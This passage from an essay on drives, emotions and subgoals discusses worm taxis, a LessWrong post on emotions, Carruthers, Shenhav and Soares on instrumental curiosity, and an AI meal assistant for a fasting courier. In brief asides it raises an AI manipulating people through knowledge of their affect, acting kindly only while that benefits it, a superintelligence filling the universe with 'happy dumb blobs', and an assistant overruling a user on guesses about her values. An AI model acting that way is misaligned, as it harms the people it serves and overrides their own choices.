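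They look for the origins of affect in *taxis*, which is movement towards or away from something, such as a worm's movement towards food. Their example is *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with a fully mapped nervous system. Its sensory cells respond to relative change. As a worm crawls through the scent of food, a rise in concentration from 10 to 20 therefore produces the same total signal as a rise from 100 to 200. The signal at any moment is

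signal = steepness of the scent (on a log scale) × speed × cos(angle)

where the angle is between the worm's direction and the direction in which the scent increases fastest. Heading straight for the food gives the full signal, heading 60 degrees to one side gives half of it, and moving away makes it negative. Sennesh and Ramstead treat this signal as the worm's reward. Other cells monitor the state of the body and determine how much each attraction counts, so hunger can make the same scent matter more.

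They suggest that evolution later adapted this system so that an animal could steer through its possible bodily states in much the same way, with valence indicating whether it was heading in a good direction. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, reward comes from getting closer to a good state rather than from being in one.

The worm is convenient to study because it doesn't learn that one event predicts a later one, so its behaviour reflects what it senses now. This also makes it very different from people. The courier works an evening shift for rent that is due next week, and Sennesh and Ramstead accept that behaviour in mice and humans follows long-run predictions. Even a complete account of worm affect would leave most of the problem of inferring human values unsolved. An AI system that understood people's affect very well could also use that knowledge to manipulate them.

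A different objection is that an agent doesn't need affect to pursue goals well. The journalist Drew Clark writes in a column, *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, that instrumental convergence requires only competence and a goal, both of which Omohundro's chess robot has.

This seems right about competence. An agent must rank outcomes somehow, but the ranking doesn't have to be felt or depend on a body. But this doesn't refute Sennesh and Ramstead, because their main concern is whether a capable agent will pursue what people value.

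Emotions might help with that in another way. *Reward Function Design* notes that most people are not ruthless, even though they are capable and pursue long-term goals. It attributes this to human social instincts, and treats them as evidence that some reward functions can produce agents that aren't ruthless either. Engineers who wanted to copy this would have to work out what those instincts reward, and the essay acknowledges that it has only part of the answer.

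## Errors about values that come from confusing the three kinds of motive

Social instincts may be what keep most people from being ruthless, but that would not show that values are made of feelings. Myles H's post *What are Emotions?*, on the forum LessWrong, comes close to concluding that they are, and then applies the idea to AI. Its central definition combines answers to the three questions about a motive: where it comes from, what it is for and what kind of state it is. Readers of the post then separated these questions.

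### Emotions as the only automatic values

Myles H likes to ask people what they ultimately want and why. People who answer "money" or "status" usually explain that it would make them happy. But if Myles H suggests that they only want to be happy, they say no and drop the subject. Wanting happiness itself seems to need no explanation. When Myles H asks people why they want to feel happy, they tend to ask whether everything is all right and recommend therapy.

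The post divides final goals into two groups. "Material" goals include survival, health, friendship and status, as well as Myles H's wish to make kinetic sculptures. "Emotional" goals include joy, love and curiosity. Evolution, society or something else has to shape an agent to value a material goal, but anyone who feels happiness automatically values it, and anyone in pain automatically dislikes the pain. Myles H therefore defines an emotion as a final goal that has value simply because someone experiences it. Evolution could have made people want sex for its own sake, but instead it made sex pleasant, so people want it as a means to pleasure.

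Myles H believes that if a rock could feel happy but couldn't think or want anything, its happiness would still be good even though the rock couldn't value it, and suggests that the universe itself values emotions.

Myles H concludes that an agent can have a goal without feeling good when it gets closer to it. This is right, and it doesn't depend on the unusual definition of emotion. Myles H also guesses that AI systems won't feel anything, because feeling probably comes from a physical or chemical process that silicon lacks. Myles H's most speculative conclusion is that a superintelligent system with no feelings or goals might search for a purpose, work out that emotions have fundamental value, and fill the universe with "happy dumb blobs". A system that already had a material goal might question it and end up doing the same.

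Hunger doesn't fit the post's two groups well. The ache is unpleasant without any training, so it counts as an emotion under this definition, as pain does. But eating when hungry seems to be a final goal that isn't a feeling and that nobody has to learn, rather than only a means to pleasure or relief. Matthen's dog eats without working out that food will make it feel better, and the rats that suddenly needed salt went straight to a lever that had only ever led to a disgusting taste. The post's word "shaped" covers both evolution and experience, so it doesn't distinguish hunger from the wish for money. The post also puts survival on its material list, although a person flinches at a lorry as automatically as she dislikes pain.

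### What readers objected to and what the author conceded

One reader of *What are Emotions?* said that learning something feels good, but being curious is neutral at best. This reader values understanding for its own sake and regards the good feeling as a bonus.

The same reader replied that people's happiness is no more a goal of the universe than a win for white is a goal of the rules of chess. On this view, values exist only in minds, so a superintelligent system that examined its goals would have no reason to settle on human feelings. Myles H partly conceded the point, referring to "the fabric of reality" rather than everything in the universe, but kept the idea. Myles H later suggested that people who think pleasant and unpleasant experiences obviously exist will more naturally believe in objective value, but admitted that the two views correlate only weakly (0.21) among philosophers.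 Even if happiness is objectively good, a machine might know this and do nothing about it. The prediction about happy blobs also assumes that knowing what is good can motivate an agent that wants nothing, which many philosophers doubt.

Two thought experiments in the replies test whether people want only feelings. In one, a giant switchboard gives every being that can feel the best possible mixture of emotions and no other experience. Most people would think something important was missing. In the other, surgery would stop a person from ever feeling happy about something she wants, even when she knew it had happened. The surgeon could add an urge to pursue it, to keep her motivated. The reader who proposed this example expects people to refuse the surgery too, and concludes that people want both the feelings and the things the feelings are about.

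Another reader thought the post confused feeling with reward. If someone hands the courier a hundred dollars, she can predict food and shelter, so she becomes more likely to repeat what she just did, whether or not she feels pleased. Predictions can build on other predictions in this way for a long time. Someone may come to care a great deal about winning arguments online, and lower her estimate of its value only when she has lost her job and is cold and hungry.

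This reply changed Myles H's mind about two things. Myles H now said that "emotion" in the post meant the felt quality of an experience and left out the other effects that define fear or anger. Myles H also accepted that evolution may give people a process for creating material goals, rather than the goals themselves. Someone may want money as a final goal because her brain has so often predicted that money would lead to feeling good, which makes the goal hard to tell from a mere means to good feelings. Myles H still maintained that the two are different, and that the sculptures matter because the work is challenging and the solution beautiful, not as a means to fun.

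*Human preferences as RL critic values* takes the earlier point about reward further and proposes that human values may be almost exactly the same as learned value. This risks a new confusion. A former gambler's brain may still give a high learned value to the sound of a slot machine, though she would be glad to lose that learned value. A defender could reply that her wish to lose it is another learned value, attached to the thought of being someone who doesn't gamble. Perhaps so, but she sides with the wish even on days when the pull of the machine is stronger, and the relative sizes of the two learned values don't explain why.

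### Whether every goal serves a feeling

*Motivational hedonism* is the theory that people's only final goals are to have pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones. On this theory, the courier's hunger, fear and work all ultimately serve her feelings. In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers shows how hedonism could follow from a theory about the brain. He begins with the idea that all decisions are based on valence. Some philosophers, including Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, think that valence is a command about one's own experience. Positive valence means roughly "more of this!" and negative valence "less of this!" If both ideas are right, every decision is an attempt to get certain experiences for oneself.

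Carruthers rejects the theory of commands. He thinks valence represents how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction, though not in those terms. When the courier considers visiting a sick friend, she imagines the visit and her brain responds with some pleasure or displeasure. Carruthers says in *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) that the pleasure becomes part of how she represents the visit. It makes the visit attractive, even if she doesn't believe she will enjoy it. The bookseller Akademika's summary of his book *Human Motives* describes the result as pluralism, which allows for real altruism and a sense of duty.

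Carruthers gives several arguments against explaining valence as a command. People stare at a gruesome accident even though seeing it is unpleasant, but a command to have less of that experience should make them look away. The brain regions that carry valence also differ from those that plan actions, where he would expect to find commands. Neither argument is decisive, because a separate system might control attention, and a command needn't be stored near the regions that carry it out. His best argument is that representing value already explains how valence guides learning and choice, so adding commands explains nothing more.

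Carruthers holds that desires can be correct or incorrect because they represent things as good. If a drug makes the courier hungry an hour after a large lunch, her hunger could, on his theory, misrepresent food as good for her. Hunger and fear would then be more alike than they seem, since both could be mistaken. But the mistake in her hunger would be about the value of eating, whereas the mistake in her fear of a parked lorry is about what the lorry will do.

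Carruthers also thinks that pleasure can be unconscious, as when signals about sugar and fat reach the brain from the gut. So even if valence decides everything, conscious feelings might not. More general evidence for hedonism is thin. According to a review of *The Moral Psychology Handbook*, Stephen Stich and his colleagues conclude that neither evolutionary theory nor the science of the mind seriously supports egoism, the broader theory that all motives are self-interested.

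The psychologist Amitai Shenhav comes closer to hedonism in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, which proposes that affect is the only kind of value that drives motivated behaviour. He uses "affect" to mean feelings of any strength, including mild satisfaction with lunch. On his account, a person at any moment has in mind several states she might end up in, how each would feel, and which actions make each more likely. Together these form a slope, or gradient, and she moves towards what she expects to feel better.

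Most theories explain how people pursue a goal once they have it, but not how they pick one. Shenhav thinks that people don't need to pick, because what we call a goal is just the direction in which their expected feelings are pushing them at the time. In his example, someone writing a grant application expects to feel good if she submits it and bad if she misses the deadline, but she is also getting hungry and has an unread email. She keeps writing until the prospect of lunch or the email has a stronger pull. He argues that a fixed ranking of goals wouldn't work, because people can put up with hunger and pain for social reasons.

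The affective gradient hypothesis offers an explanation for why people keep goals that make them feel worse. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026), an account of a talk Shenhav gave in March 2026, describes "affective cliffs". A person can sit through a dull talk because leaving would feel worse. She doesn't keep deciding to stay, but if she thought of walking out mid-sentence, she would immediately sense how awful it would feel. One of Shenhav's students asked people to list their goals for the next day and how they would feel about completing or not completing each one. Bad feelings about not completing a goal were an even better predictor of which goals people pursued than good feelings about completing it.

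The finding that expected feelings predict behaviour doesn't show that people pursue goals for the sake of feelings. Because a father cares about his daughter, he expects to feel terrible if he fails to collect her from school. His expected guilt would predict his behaviour just as well if his ultimate goal were her safety rather than avoiding guilt.

A better test would offer people the feeling without the goal. Suppose the courier has promised to visit her friend. She expects the visit to feel like −2 on some scale, because she is tired and the friend is in pain. Going home would feel like −5, because she would feel guilty. But she could take a pill that would make her forget the promise and have an enjoyable evening, which would feel like +1. If she cared only about how she would feel, she would take the pill. Most people in her position probably wouldn't take it.

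Shenhav could reply that the thought of taking the pill feels bad to her now. But then a present feeling is leading her to choose a future that will feel worse, and her goal is the visit. This is close to Carruthers's position. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing as an account of what makes options attractive than of what people ultimately want.

Shenhav's hypothesis also has some trouble explaining the rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets when they were full but seldom opened the flap to get them. According to Hadi, the hypothesis predicts that the same representation of an outcome drives both reflexive and deliberate behaviour. Yet the rats seemed to value the pellets at the lever but not at the flap. Shenhav could say that the two places brought different expectations to mind. Rosa Cao raised another objection at the talk, asking whether the theory was reinforcement learning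 under another name, with affect as the reward. Shenhav partly agreed, but said that standard reinforcement learning has to store values for actions in advance, while his theory needs only the few outcomes that a person has in mind.

### Curiosity by calculation and charging without hunger

An artificial agent could pursue goals without affect, whatever is true of people. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares argues against expecting an AI system to be curious because it has to learn. He separates three things called curiosity: a kind of fun that people value for its own sake, an evolved drive, and a set of behaviours useful for understanding the world. A capable AI system needs the behaviours. When something surprises it, it should probably investigate until it can explain what happened. But it could do this because it has calculated that a better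 understanding will help with its goal, just as it could avoid danger by calculation.

It would be a mistake to infer from an AI system's curious behavior that it shares at least one human value. Some people also hope that a curious AI system would keep humans around because we are interesting. Soares replies that even a system with a real drive to satisfy its curiosity could probably find more efficient ways to satisfy it.

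One reader adds that curiosity and play evolved under constraints that machines may not have. A kitten has to practise pouncing because it can't inherit its mother's skill, but engineers can copy a trained robot cat's skills into a new body. A group of robots that shared their experience could explore without any of them being curious. Each could keep acting on a different theory until it succeeded or broke, and all of them would learn from the results.

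Another reader expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default, because a system must become intelligent before it can calculate the benefits of exploring, and rewarding exploration is an effective way to make it intelligent. This is a good reason to expect some systems to have the drive, which Soares doesn't rule out. But as he argues, the useful behaviour still doesn't prove that a system has the drive. Some of his readers apply the same reasoning to kindness. An agent might act kindly because doing so benefits it, and it would stop when the benefit ended.

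Hunger is an easier case to check. A delivery robot could keep its battery charged in at least three ways: charge at a fixed time every night, go to the charger whenever the battery falls to 20 percent, or calculate how much energy its next round will take and charge accordingly. The table shows what the robot would do in the evening with each method.

| Situation | Fixed schedule | 20 percent rule | Calculation |
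|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at 50%, next round needs 30% | Charges | Doesn't charge | Doesn't charge |
| Battery at 50%, next round needs 70% | Charges | Doesn't charge, and has to interrupt the round | Charges |
| Battery at 10%, no more deliveries ever | Charges | Charges | Doesn't charge |

The 20 percent rule is the closest to a drive because it responds to the robot's present state and keeps operating when the energy has no further use. For the robot that calculates, charging is an instrumental goal, and for the robot on a schedule, it is only a routine. All three can keep their batteries charged for years, and none has to be hungry as the courier is. A person who has lost her appetite after an illness can likewise eat at set times because she knows she has to.

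### What a person on a fast feels, wants and endorses

The courier can also be hungry and decide not to eat. Suppose she has chosen to fast until sunset for religious reasons, and at four o'clock she rides past a bakery. She feels hollow and a little irritable, and she wants bread, but she endorses going without it. When she thinks it over, she believes she should keep the fast. One of the replies to *What are Emotions?* draws a similar distinction between liking, wanting and endorsing. A happy blob might like being happy and want more of it, but it couldn't endorse anything, because it can't make plans.

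Suppose the courier has an AI assistant that orders her meals. If it aimed to improve her feelings, it would order the bread, or perhaps a drug that takes away her hunger. But going hungry may be part of the point of the fast, in which case the drug would spoil it. An assistant that followed her wants would notice her slowing down outside the bakery and offer her a roll. One that followed what she endorses would stop showing her menus and have a meal ready at sunset.

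*Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book explains that when a task has no right answer, such as writing a poem, developers train AI systems on people's preferences between possible answers. Researchers adopted this method partly to pursue complicated aims such as "human values". But a person's choice can reflect any of the motives that conflict during a fast. If the assistant asked the courier to choose between bread and waiting, she might choose waiting the evening before and bread at four in the afternoon. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, and the fast is a simple example of why they might not.

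The assistant should normally follow what the courier endorses. But if she has diabetes and becomes shaky and confused, those symptoms are a warning that she may not have considered when she planned the fast. Someone with anorexia may sincerely endorse starving herself because of her illness. The courier could also change her mind. If she buys a roll, the assistant can't tell from this alone whether she has given in or decided that the fast was a mistake, so it should ask her. Otherwise it might start overruling her based on its guesses about what she really values. It should treat her hunger and her wish for bread as evidence about what would be good for her, not as instructions.

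### What each kind of motive lets us infer

Knowing what kind of motive an agent has helps us predict its behavior, but often less than people assume. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone who is about to drive to the supermarket for chocolate when she hears that an earthquake has destroyed its stock. She no longer has any reason to drive there, get into the car or take her keys, but she still craves chocolate.

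Inferences about welfare (how well life is going for the agent itself) need the most care, because an agent with an emotion in Cosmides and Tooby's sense may feel nothing. In the table, "drive" means a built-in motive like hunger, not a drive in Omohundro's sense.

| What we want to know | "It has a drive" | "It has an emotion" | "It has a subgoal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the motive persist? | It will probably return after the agent satisfies it, even when it serves no further purpose | It often fades when the situation changes or the agent sees it differently, but it can last longer | It should end when it stops serving the final goal, unless old learned value keeps it going |
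| Will the agent ever have enough? | Yes, if the drive has a target, as hunger does; otherwise perhaps not | It depends on the emotion; fear usually ends with safety, but anger may feed itself | Only if the final goal needs a limited amount; money and security can always be useful |
| What will the agent give up for it? | More as the need grows, though other motives can still win | Possibly a great deal for a short time, including things it will later regret losing | No more than the subgoal adds to its final goals, if it plans well |
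| Does the agent's welfare depend on it? | Not necessarily; we need separate evidence that the agent feels the need | Yes, if "emotion" means a conscious feeling; otherwise we can't tell | Not on the subgoal alone; failure may still matter to an agent that has feelings or cares about the final goal |
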